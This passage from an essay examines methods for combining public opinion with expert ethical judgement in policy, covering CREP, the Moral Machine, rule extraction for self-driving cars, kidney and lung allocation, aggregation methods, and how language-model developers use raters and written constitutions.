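Part of the evidence on numbers and age comes from *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the public about newborn babies. It included a version of a case from the philosopher John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that a rescuer who can save either one person or five should toss a coin, to give everybody the same chance. According to the 2021 account of CREP, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five and two chose the coin. The original study gives the figures as 88 of 90, and says that 109 people completed the questionnaire. Both results are about 98 per cent, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

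The rest of the survey was about a hospital with one intensive-care bed and two critically ill infants. Respondents could admit either infant or toss a coin. In all but one of the scenarios, most people chose the infant with the better prognosis or the cheaper treatment. The exception was a choice between an infant who would live for 40 years and one who would live for 41, where two-thirds tossed a coin. When the infants had a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of survival, 53 per cent still chose the infant with the better chance.

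Savulescu and colleagues rely on the coin tosses to suggest that only large differences in age should matter. But Arora and colleagues chose newborns partly to set age aside. Their respondents compared how long two infants would live, whereas a child and an old woman also differ in how long they have already lived. Savulescu and colleagues also present the coin tosses as evidence of what people prefer behind a veil of ignorance. But only two scenarios had a version with a veil, in which respondents imagined that either infant could be their own. Those scenarios were about disability and the chance of survival, not life expectancy, and the veil made no significant difference in either.

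The respondents were a small group of online workers, mostly American, each paid a dollar. Arora and colleagues warn that the answers may be uncritical first reactions and depend on how the researchers presented the cases. The second step of CREP is supposed to remove such answers. The lifeboat result is so one-sided that it would probably hold up in a better survey, but the result for small differences in life expectancy is much less secure.

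### When the theories disagree

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. They say only that a policy based on it may be legitimate but would have "qualified moral justification". This is a large gap, because a procedure for combining theories is needed mainly when they disagree. The preference for sparing the young, the main point on which the public and the German commission disagree, is one such case. Four years later, Savulescu still described the choice between changing a theory and changing an intuition as "work to be done".

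They do suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. This risks circularity. If utilitarianism gains weight because the public wants to spare the young, and then supports sparing the young, the public's preference is in effect being used to justify itself. Policymakers could avoid this by setting each theory's weight in advance, using people's judgements about other issues.

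A defender of CREP could also reply that it only needs to remove the policies that no reasonable theory supports, leaving the legislature to choose among the rest. In the crash case, this would rule out favouring women and leave two defensible policies on age. That is useful, but it is much less than a method for turning preferences into policy, and a legislature could probably have ruled out favouring women without CREP.

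### Choosing the theories

The result also depends on who chooses the theories. Among Kantianism, contractualism and utilitarianism, two of the three support saving more lives. If policymakers replaced contractualism with Taurek's strict egalitarianism, only one would, and they would have to discard one of the public's strongest preferences.

Contractualism and utilitarianism may not provide independent support for a policy, either. If people behind the veil of ignorance have an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives them the best average prospects, they will make the same choices as utilitarians. The economist John Harsanyi used this reasoning to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls rejected it because he thought people behind the veil would give priority to whoever ended up worst off. Arora and colleagues describe a similar dispute about medical treatment. Peter Singer and others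 think people behind the veil would treat the patient with the better prognosis, while John Harris thinks they would be cautious and prefer a lottery. Savulescu and colleagues may therefore be counting one argument twice when they say that the two theories agree.

The paper's version of Kantianism is also unusually opposed to counting lives. Even the German commission, which the paper presents as Kantian, was willing to consider counting lives when everyone involved is already in danger. On that reading of the theory, the preference for saving more lives would be more acceptable to Kantians than the table suggests.

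A flexible list creates another problem, because someone can usually find a principle to support a popular preference. Savulescu considers whether to save a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old when each would live another 20 years. His surveys found that the public favours the younger person. Utilitarians have no reason to agree, since the benefit is the same, so he appeals to desert, arguing that the younger person has had less life and deserves more. Harris would treat the two equally, because he thinks everyone below about 70 has the same claim to reach that age. Savulescu also discusses an argument that gives the most value to people who have invested heavily in plans they haven't yet fulfilled. It would put people in their thirties and forties first, ahead of young children, whom most of the public wants to protect.

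Savulescu accepts that a complete exercise would include more theories, and he doesn't claim to have settled the question of age. Policymakers could reduce their own influence by publishing their list of theories before they see the survey results and checking whether removing any one theory changes a verdict. The rejection of sex as a feature would easily pass this check. The approval of saving more lives would fail, because removing either contractualism or utilitarianism leaves the other two theories tied, and the public's preference has to decide. Legislators would at least learn from the check which conclusions depend on the choice of theories.

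### Who applies the filters

People with expertise in ethics or policy have the last word before a recommendation reaches the legislature. Savulescu and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a small group is unavoidable when an issue is technically complex, and that the group can include lay people and those most affected. Its members are supposed to look for coherence between the public's intuitions and the main theories rather than consult their own intuitions. The public also gives its views first, so the experts have to start from them.

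These are reasonable safeguards, but experts also have discretion at the earlier stages. A researcher needs a moral standard to decide which preferences to remove as prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues note that people who see disability as a mere difference might want to screen out the preference for non-disabled people before comparing it with a theory. Others would keep it and test it against the theory. A legislature that can reject the final recommendation may still never hear about a preference that researchers removed at the start.

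A later version of CREP adds experts' preferences to the public's in the first step and gives extra weight to views that both groups share. Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, describe how Grimwade and colleagues applied CREP to trials that deliberately infect volunteers, surveying UK citizens and specialists in such trials. At every level of risk, the specialists were more willing than the citizens to let volunteers take part. Giving extra weight to shared views doesn't settle which group should prevail when they differ. If specialists also apply the last filter, their greater tolerance of risk could affect the result at both steps.

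Publishing the reasons for each decision would make this easier to detect. Savulescu recommends setting out the relevant values in a decision tree, so critics can see where they disagree and propose changes. He and Dominic Wilkinson drew one up for allocating ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its compulsory first step gives priority to patients whose chance of survival improves most with a ventilator and who need it for the shortest time. If ten patients have a 20 per cent chance of surviving with a ventilator, ten others an 80 per cent chance, and none would survive without one, treating the second group saves about eight people instead of two. Later steps, such as a lottery or priority for the young, are optional.

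The decision tree is clear, but it is only a partial test of CREP. Savulescu says that he and Wilkinson surveyed the public extensively but did not try to make its values cohere with ethical theories. They chose the first step partly because saving more lives was so popular in the Moral Machine, a survey about cars, whereas CREP is supposed to use judgements about the technology in question. Respondents to their own surveys about ventilators did, however, also favour saving more lives. Time may also have been short. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, who include Savulescu, acknowledge that consulting the public takes planning and money that may not be available in an emergency, and that the arguments for CREP "are not conclusive".

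### Whether the Moral Machine passes the first screen

The Moral Machine's users were self-selected and disproportionately young men, but Savulescu and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the nine preferences are real and global. They say that many thousands of people from other groups gave similar answers, and that results were the same whether users saw pictures or only text.

This is too generous by the standards of their own procedure. More answers from volunteers don't make a sample representative. Comparing pictures with text tests one kind of framing, but not the effect of leaving out equal treatment as an answer option, which Bigman and Gray had shown to be large the year before. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites another survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, even if this didn't lead to the best outcome. That is hard to reconcile with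 a strong preference for saving more lives.

Savulescu and colleagues also use behaviour to support the stated preferences, but some of their evidence is about institutions. They point out that transplant rules sometimes consider age, and that health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which measure how long and how well a patient will live and favour younger patients. Experts write most such rules, so while these practices may show that counting age is defensible, they are weak evidence that the public's answers match its behaviour.

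Better data would not change the verdict on sex, because all three theories oppose counting it. The verdict on age is less certain, because Bigman and Gray's data conflict with the Moral Machine's slider data on whether people still favour the young when they can choose equality. If Bigman and Gray are right, the public sides with the Kantians, and weighting theories by their fit with public opinion would favour ignoring age. These problems count against this application of CREP more than against the method, since researchers can run a better survey. But the people who designed the filter let doubtful data through it, so others may well do the same.

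### Revising surveys and philosophy in turn

In Lima and Cha's "descriptive AI ethics", surveys and philosophy repeatedly influence each other, whereas CREP mostly moves in one direction, from preferences to policy. Their main example is the *responsibility gap*. When a system that learns for itself harms someone, its designers may not have been able to predict or control what it did, so it is unclear whom to hold responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can close this gap.

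Surveys find that people blame automated systems, though less than they blame humans, and want to punish them while recognising that punishment wouldn't work. A policymaker using CREP might screen out this wish to punish as a confused preference, whereas in Lima and Cha's model it is a reason for more research. Philosophers could ask what people want from punishment, such as compensation, an admission of fault or a guarantee that the harm won't recur. Researchers could then test each possibility separately, and lawmakers might find that a compulsory insurance fund satisfies most people without punishing a machine.

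This approach is better at discovering what a preference means, so policymakers who use it are less likely to discard one too soon. But Lima and Cha don't say when the loop should stop or which preferences policymakers should reject, whereas CREP has a test and an end point. A carmaker that needs a decision rule by next year would therefore get little help from Lima and Cha's approach.

The two can be combined. Savulescu and colleagues want ethical theory to influence which questions researchers ask. For example, they think surveys should examine whether it matters who was responsible for the risk. They also want someone to collect the decisions that cars make on the road and check them against ethical theories, since programmers may not foresee everything a complex system will do. If the results of these checks led to new surveys, CREP would become a loop too. Lima and Cha would warn that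 companies have an incentive to ignore public input and shape regulation to suit themselves, so universities and public organisations should probably lead the process.

### Compared with a referendum

Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare CREP with referendums, a simpler way to give the public a say. Their example is whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their priority for treatment. They argue that a referendum gives too coarse an answer, because it doesn't record people's reasons or the conditions they would attach, and that it risks a tyranny of the majority.

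Suppose 55 per cent of voters agree that patients who contributed to their illness should have lower priority. Some are thinking only of people who keep drinking after a liver transplant, and others of everyone who has ever smoked. A hospital can't tell from the result what priority to give a woman who started smoking at 14 and gave up at 30. Researchers using CREP could ask about such cases, find out why people answered as they did, and remove answers that seem to rest on prejudice.

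Tsiakiri and colleagues conclude that CREP can give a policy more substantive legitimacy than a referendum. The argument about detail is convincing, but the conclusion about legitimacy follows largely from how they define it. In their view, a legitimate policy must give people a chance to take part, and must also match public opinion after someone has filtered it for bias and examined the reasons behind it. CREP includes this filtering and a referendum doesn't. Someone who thinks legitimacy comes from an equal vote would reach the opposite conclusion, and would ask who authorised the people doing the filtering.

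A government could use CREP to draft a detailed policy and then hold a referendum on it, but voters may not accept the draft. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* describes how a citizens' assembly in British Columbia spent 11 months choosing a new electoral system, but the proposal failed in a referendum. Almost 58 per cent of voters supported it in that 2005 vote, just short of the 60 per cent it needed, so the assembly was closer to public opinion than the defeat suggests. Still, a small assembly can't reliably predict what a majority would accept after the same discussion, and its agreement doesn't amount to public consent. CREP's large surveys only partly solve this problem, because most respondents never take part in the deliberation.

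## Letting experts set the limits and the public set the weights

Under CREP, researchers collect the public's preferences and a small group then screens them. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad and colleagues propose the reverse order for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, with experts deciding which features may count before the public judges any cases. Organ allocation offers two other ways to divide the work. The United States has used one of them since 2023, ranking lung patients with weights that a committee chose after consulting patients and hospital staff.

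### From sixteen dilemmas to a rule

Experts first choose features that can conflict, such as the number of people saved and whether those people obeyed the law. Researchers build dilemmas from these features, present them to the public and record the majority's choice in each. They then apply *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of weights.

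Awad and colleagues illustrate this kind of rule with a care robot whose patient refuses a medicine. The robot can accept the refusal or notify the doctor. In their example, it should notify the doctor if at least one of two conditions holds:

- notifying does better by at least 1 level at preventing harm;
- notifying does better by at least 2 levels at providing benefit, and worse by at most 1 level at respecting the patient's autonomy.

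Under this logical rule, one level of harm is always enough to call the doctor, whereas a weighted sum would let a large enough loss of autonomy outweigh a small harm. Awad and colleagues chose logical rules partly because weights can't express such relationships, and partly because a critic can trace each condition back to the cases that produced it.

The self-driving car study used 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In each, the car can continue or swerve, and there is one person in one lane and two in the other. One side is crossing legally and the other illegally, and one side is male and the other female. Eight of the dilemmas involve adults and eight involve children. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 answers, between 400 and 1,800 per dilemma.

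In the first dilemma, two men are crossing legally in front of the car and a woman is crossing illegally in the next lane. The car will kill the men if it continues and the woman if it swerves. Awad and colleagues score each action on six duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it.

| Duty | Continue | Swerve | Swerve minus continue |
|---|---|---|---|
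| Spare more people | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spare females | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Spare adults | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spare law-abiding people | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spare males | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spare the young | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the car continue scores −1 for sparing law-abiding people because the only person it spares is breaking the law, and −2 for sparing males because it kills two men. The scoring is slightly uneven, since killing someone lowers an option's score for sparing people of their sex but not its score for the number of people spared. Whoever designs the scores makes choices like this before the public answers any questions.

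The majority wanted the car to swerve, so the last column, (1, −2, 1, 3, 4, 0), is an example of a preferable action. The same numbers with reversed signs are an example of an action the rule should reject. A rule consists of one or more lists of minimum differences. One action is preferable to another if its differences meet every minimum in at least one list. A car with three or more options can compare them in pairs.

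Awad and colleagues extract rules in two ways. The first starts with the loosest possible rule, in which every minimum is −4, and tightens it until no rejected action qualifies. The second, called *Find-S*, starts with the strictest rule, in which every minimum is 4, and lowers each minimum only as far as the next preferred action requires. Awad and colleagues recommend the first for guiding machines, because it covers more new situations, and the second for stating a policy.

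### Checking the extracted rule

Before using real answers, Awad and colleagues tested their method on verdicts that followed an invented policy of sparing adults who obey the law and as many children as possible. The Moral Machine majorities agreed with these verdicts except in cases 4, 6, 10 and 14, where they saved one child crossing legally instead of two crossing illegally. The majority therefore spared whoever was crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas.

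The published Find-S table appears to use the invented verdicts in those four cases, even though the paper interprets the result as the policy behind the Moral Machine data. The error begins at case 4. After three cases, the minimum for sparing law-abiding people is 3. The invented verdict saves the two jaywalking girls, a difference of −3 on legality, so it lowers that minimum to −3. The real majority saved the boy crossing legally, a difference of +3, so the minimum should have stayed at 3. Recalculating the rule from the published scores, with the reported majority verdict in all 16 cases, gives different minimums for two duties.

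| | People | Females | Adults | Law-abiding | Males | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published minimums | −1 | −4 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Recalculated minimums | −1 | −4 | −1 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The legality difference is always 3 or −3 in these dilemmas, so a minimum of −3 excludes nothing. In all eight dilemmas about adults, both actions satisfy the published rule, including the one the majority rejected. In the recalculated rule, only the legality minimum excludes anything, because every other minimum is the lowest value in the 16 cases. The recalculated rule fits the finding that Awad and colleagues report from the data, "spare the legal over the illegal". Their looser rule, from the first method, also matches all 16 majority verdicts, so the mistake seems to affect only the Find-S result.

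Even the correct rules handle a simpler crash badly. Suppose one man is crossing legally and another illegally. Sparing the first man scores 1 on legality and sparing the second scores −1, a difference of 2. The recalculated minimum is 3, so neither action qualifies as preferable. The looser rule allows a difference as low as −2, so both do. Neither rule lets an engineer choose between the two men, although every majority in the data favoured the law-abiding side. The dilemmas always set one person against two, so the software had no example with a difference in legality smaller than 3. Whoever selects the cases should therefore vary the size of each difference as well as its direction.

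The looser rule also contains conditions about sex. An action qualifies only if it is not too much worse at sparing females, or if it is sufficiently better at sparing males. Legality alone explains all 16 verdicts, so these conditions are a by-product of how the software searches for a rule. A car that followed them could still treat men and women differently in a new situation, which German law forbids. Awad and colleagues would let researchers test sex as a conflicting feature only if experts approved. Experts should also check the finished rule, since a feature they allowed into the dilemmas for realism can end up determining who lives.

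Another drawback of majority verdicts is that they discard the size of the majority. If 51 per cent of 400 people choose to swerve, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. The software would treat this verdict just like one that 95 per cent supported. The respondents were also as unrepresentative as the Moral Machine's other users, and Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample instead.

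They suggest that "spare the legal" might help settle what the German commission left open in rule 9, by supporting a car that protects its driver when the people outside are breaking the law. But all 16 dilemmas set pedestrians against other pedestrians. People may want a car to favor pedestrians who obeyed the signal, and still not want it to kill a jaywalker to save the person who brought the car onto the road. A designer would have to ask separately about choices between drivers and pedestrians.

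### Public weights for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, a patient with a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with another patient in the same position. An algorithm searches for the best set of swaps. Often several sets allow the same number of transplants, so someone has to decide which patients receive one.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, let the public choose the features as well as the weights. They asked 100 online participants which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not take into account. Age had 80 answers in favour and ten against. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, had 53 in favour, general health had 44, and having dependants was fourth with 18. The researchers had mentioned age as an example in their instructions, so its lead is probably exaggerated.

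They turned the three most popular features into eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 participants chose between all 28 possible pairs. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank 94 per cent of the time when that profile appeared, and the 70-year-old with cancer who drank heavily 6 per cent of the time. Participants counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted cancer.

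The researchers then estimated a score for each profile with the Bradley–Terry model. The top profile scored 1, the same patient with cancer scored 0.236, and the bottom profile scored 0.003. According to the model, people would choose the top patient over the one with cancer 81 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.236). Freedman and colleagues warn that a score about four times as high does not make saving the top patient four times as important, because the scores predict how often people choose a patient, not how much they think is at stake.

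The algorithm uses the scores only after it has protected the total number of transplants:

1. Find the largest number of patients, Q, who can receive a kidney.
2. Among all sets of swaps that give kidneys to at least Q patients, choose the one with the highest total score.

Two low-scoring patients always take priority over one high-scoring patient. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because their respondents had never compared different numbers of patients, so the scores were no guide to such choices.

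In a simulation of five years of daily matching, the algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients with or without the public's scores. But when it used the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The scores mostly affected patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB. So even when the scores only break ties, they can matter a great deal to an individual patient.

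The exact scores mattered much less than their order. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results hardly changed. Such a replacement can change which patients the algorithm chooses. Suppose it must save either one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, or two patients with the second-best profile. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second pair has the higher total under the nearly equal scores (1.998 to 1.993). Such choices evidently had little effect in the simulations.

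Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores on real patients. Their respondents may not have known the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, and a real exchange would need advice from doctors and representation for patients and donors. An ethics committee might also reject the penalty for drinking as a punishment for past behaviour, but the method has no step for doing so. Because the method puts the number of transplants ahead of the public's weights, those weights can't reduce the number of lives saved overall, but they can still reflect prejudice against particular kinds of patient.

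### Weighting the goals of lung allocation

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs organ allocation in the United States. Its lung committee first chose the goals for allocating donated lungs, using the requirements of federal law. In 2020 it invited patients, professionals and the public to weight those goals. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people compared the goals in pairs. The analytic hierarchy process then turned their answers into weights.

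In 2021 the committee proposed scoring each patient out of 100 points. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the score as a weighted sum of the patient's ratings on each feature.

OPTN introduced the score in March 2023 and changed it in May 2026. The table gives each weight as a percentage. The old policy's figures are estimates of the priorities implied by how it ranked patients for adult donors' lungs. The community's figures give six groups of participants equal influence.

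| | Old policy | Community | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes matching harder | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Age (being under 18 in the later columns) | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having been a living donor | none | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficient placement, such as short distances | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

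A weight has no clear meaning until someone specifies the range of outcomes it covers. The old policy's 81 per cent weight for distance looks absurd because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the weight was much lower, although still the largest.

Alcorn cautions that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". Transplant-hospital professionals made up 44 per cent of participants and patients 31 per cent. The groups also disagreed. When weighing urgency against survival after the transplant, members of the general public gave survival 64 per cent of the weight, while hospital professionals gave it 44 per cent. People who work for the organisations that recover organs ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

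The committee treated the community's weights as a starting point. It commissioned simulations of ten sets of weights in two rounds, partly to see what the community's priorities would do in practice. In the second round, all six sets cut simulated waiting-list deaths from 435 to between 231 and 280. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that giving children more than 30 per cent of the points would bring them no further benefit. Participants, who spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise, could not have worked this out themselves.

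The public also influenced the design through its comments. Some participants objected that one year was too short a period for judging survival after a transplant, an objection the committee could not have learned about from the weights alone. The committee switched to five years after analysts confirmed that they could predict five-year survival about as reliably as one-year survival.

The committee also controlled the ratings that the weights multiply. A linear scale would give a patient who expects to live half a year without a transplant half of the 25 points for urgency, or 12.5. The committee chose a curve that rises steeply as death approaches, and under it the same patient gets about 4.2:

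25 × (25^0.5 − 1) / 24 ≈ 4.2

Miller and Alcorn explain that losing a day matters more to someone with four days left than to someone with a hundred. This is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. A participant who gave urgency a high weight might not have realised that this patient would get only a third of the points a linear scale would give.

Early evidence about the new system is encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after transplants. These results support the scoring system as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the community's advice, because the committee changed the weights, the measures and the use of distance at the same time.

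On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of efficient placement from 10 to 15 per cent, because organisations had increasingly been offering lungs outside the official order (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025). The board reduced every other weight by the same proportion, so the balance between children and urgent patients, for example, stayed the same. But efficient placement now counts about 59 per cent more relative to each of the other goals (for a goal that had a weight of 25 per cent, the ratio rose from 10/25 to 15/23.61), leaving aside a simultaneous change in how the score rates distance.

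Patients and transplant doctors objected in public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Several complained that the board had acted without first consulting the public and against the unanimous advice of the lung committee, as did the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. The change will expire after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently, and the board had to seek public comments in the meantime. Still, the dispute shows how little an advisory exercise protects the public's weights. Efficiency came last in the community's average ranking, and the board could increase its weight without asking the community again. A designer who wants the public's weights to stay in place needs a rule about who may change them and on what grounds.

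### Filtering, averaging and tie-breaking

In these cases, experts and the public supply different inputs. Sometimes both groups instead judge the same options, and a designer has to combine their scores. Suppose a carmaker is considering four decision rules for unavoidable crashes. Rule A favours children, B favours people who obey the law, C minimises the expected number of injuries, and D brakes without leaving the lane. A breaks a legal constraint because it uses age. The public and a panel of experts rate each rule from 0 to 1, with these invented results:

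| Rule | Public | Experts | Average with 20% expert share | With 50% | With 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.74** | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | **0.70** | 0.76 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |

*Filtering* removes every option that breaks a constraint, then picks the remaining option with the highest public score. Here, it removes rule A and picks rule B.

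*Averaging* gives the experts a share, s, of the total influence:

combined score = (1 − s) × public score + s × expert score

A wins if the experts' share is below 0.3, C wins between 0.3 and 0.75, and D wins above that. B never wins, although both groups find it at least moderately acceptable. When A and C tie, both score 0.66 and B scores 0.64. B would need an expert score above about 0.57 to win at even one share.

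*Tie-breaking* gives one group priority and consults the other only when the first group's best options have similar scores. If experts have priority and the designer treats options that score within 0.1 of the experts' favourite as tied with it, C and D remain. The public prefers C, so C wins.

The three methods can therefore produce three different decisions from the same scores. The choice of method depends on what the scores mean and how much authority each group has. A designer can't find the right method by collecting more scores, because none of the scores is wrong.

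### When to use each method

Filtering makes sense when a limit is binding regardless of what the public prefers, as with the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. It assumes that someone with the authority to set the limit has done so, and that engineers can tell whether an option breaks it. Testing preferences against ethical theories, as CREP does, is one way to decide what to propose as a limit. But the experts' scores no longer count once options pass the filter, so B wins even though the experts much prefer C.

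Too many constraints can also leave the public with nothing to decide. If the experts excluded every rule they rated below 0.85, only D would remain. In a real crash, every possible path might break a constraint. If a car may never mount the pavement or cross into oncoming traffic, and a lorry blocks its lane, the filter removes all its options. The designer then needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible in the lane.

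Averaging requires much stronger assumptions. First, a point on the public's scale has to mean the same as a point on the experts'. If the experts' share is 0.4, C wins. But if the experts had used only the lower half of the scale, halving all their scores, A would win by 0.56 to 0.52. The experts' ranking and the relative gaps between their scores would be unchanged, yet the car would follow the rule they like least. Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 would hide how strongly each group feels, just as rescaling individual people's weights does.

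Second, averaging lets enthusiasm in one group offset opposition in the other, so A can win despite breaking a constraint. A designer can avoid this by removing options that break a constraint before averaging. Without A, B wins when the experts' share is below 0.25, C wins between 0.25 and 0.75, and D wins above 0.75. Someone still has to justify the share, and there is no obvious reason to give experts 20 per cent rather than 40.

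These problems mostly disappear when both groups are estimating the same fact. Suppose engineers predict that a narrow overtaking gap will injure 4 cyclists per million manoeuvres, while an estimate based on cyclists' reports is 6. Both figures use the same unit, and past predictions can show how much to trust each source. If the evidence supports giving the engineers' figure 70 per cent of the weight, the combined estimate is 4.6. Averaging works well for this kind of question but poorly for deciding whether a car may favour children.

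Tie-breaking requires agreement on whose criterion comes first, but it doesn't require a common scale, because it never adds one group's scores to the other's. Freedman and colleagues give first priority to matching as many patients as possible with kidneys. Few people would object to that priority, and it leaves many ties for the public's weights to settle. But OPTN calculates lung scores to four decimal places, so ties are rare and a tie-breaking rule for lungs affects almost nobody. A designer can give the public a lot of influence or almost none by choosing how finely to measure the first criterion.

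The margin for a tie has a similar effect. With a margin of 0.05, only D remains in the carmaker's example, and the experts get their favourite. With a margin of 0.4, B also qualifies and the public chooses it. The designer should have a reason for the margin, such as how uncertain the experts' scores are. Awad and colleagues instead suggest turning to the public when experts can't reach a consensus. That avoids choosing a number, but it lets a single panel member decide whether a question goes to the public, by holding out or giving in.

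A carmaker that has already seen the scores could make any of the four rules win by choosing a suitable method, share or margin. Seth Baum warns about this kind of choice, in which designers try several procedures and keep the most convenient one. The carmaker should therefore publish its constraints, its method and any share or margin before it collects the scores, and let a regulator check that it kept to them.

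## How developers of language models combine the two

Companies that make chatbots already use both expert and public input, but they rarely commit in advance to a method of combining them. Their problem is broader than a carmaker's because a chatbot has to respond whether someone asks for a joke about a religion, a safe dose of a drug or an opinion on abortion, and nobody can list every request beforehand. Developers therefore train the model on examples or general principles and rely on it to extend them to new cases.

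### Training on comparisons and on principles

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces two or more answers to the same request and a person picks the best one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula that researchers used for kidney patients. The developer then trains the language model further so that it is more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns features and weights from the choices, so nobody has to write them down.

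Constitutional AI replaces many of these human choices with choices by an AI model, which compares answers using a written principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anyone who reads the list of principles can see which features count. The list can also imply weights without giving numbers, because an idea that appears in several principles has more chances to affect training.

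Steingrüber and Baum point out that either method can use expert or public input. They use this point against Schuster and Kilov, who argue that crowdsourced judgements, human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to be democratic. Whether the procedure is democratic depends on how people choose the rule that the method puts into the machine. If a company let the winner of a bowling tournament write the constitution, the procedure would be undemocratic even if anyone could enter.

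### Hired raters

Paid workers make many of the human choices. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The companies published the most detail about their early models.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each request. It screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with its researchers on how to rank answers and which content was sensitive. It told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages without changing their mind.

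The screening matters as much as the instructions. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants think a chatbot should answer a question about drug doses and 40 think it should refuse. The company's researchers also think it should refuse, so applicants who agree with them are more likely to pass the screening test. If 12 of the 60 and 36 of the 40 pass, 75 per cent of the raters will favour refusing, compared with 40 per cent of the applicants.

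Anthropic came closer to an ordinary survey in a 2022 project that preceded Claude. It let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement with its researchers. But it had workers judge separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. The researchers then decided how much helpfulness to give up to avoid harm by adjusting how much each set of judgements counted.

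Hired raters are therefore a mixed source, because their choices are survey data but the company largely sets the criteria. A reward model trained on those choices predicts what selected workers prefer when they follow the company's guidelines, which may be quite different from what they or anyone else would want from a chatbot. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this. Meta gathered about 1.4 million for Llama 2, but its raters still followed the company's guidelines, with one set for helpfulness and another for safety.

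Chalkidis found that all six families aim at roughly the same three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. These objectives come from a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Development teams most likely chose them on behalf of their employers, but who chose them is undocumented for half of the families. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT reflected their own preferences and, by proxy, their company's. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the same year that such decisions shouldn't be left to researchers alone, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might oversee them. These concerns don't reappear in later documentation from either company.

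### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI, asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the project as an experiment in how democratic processes can influence AI development. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles make democratic oversight easier than traditional training methods do, because the public can read and contribute to them.

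*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because they had given poor data in a pilot. This probably improved the answers, but it also left out people who know little about chatbots and may still be affected by them.

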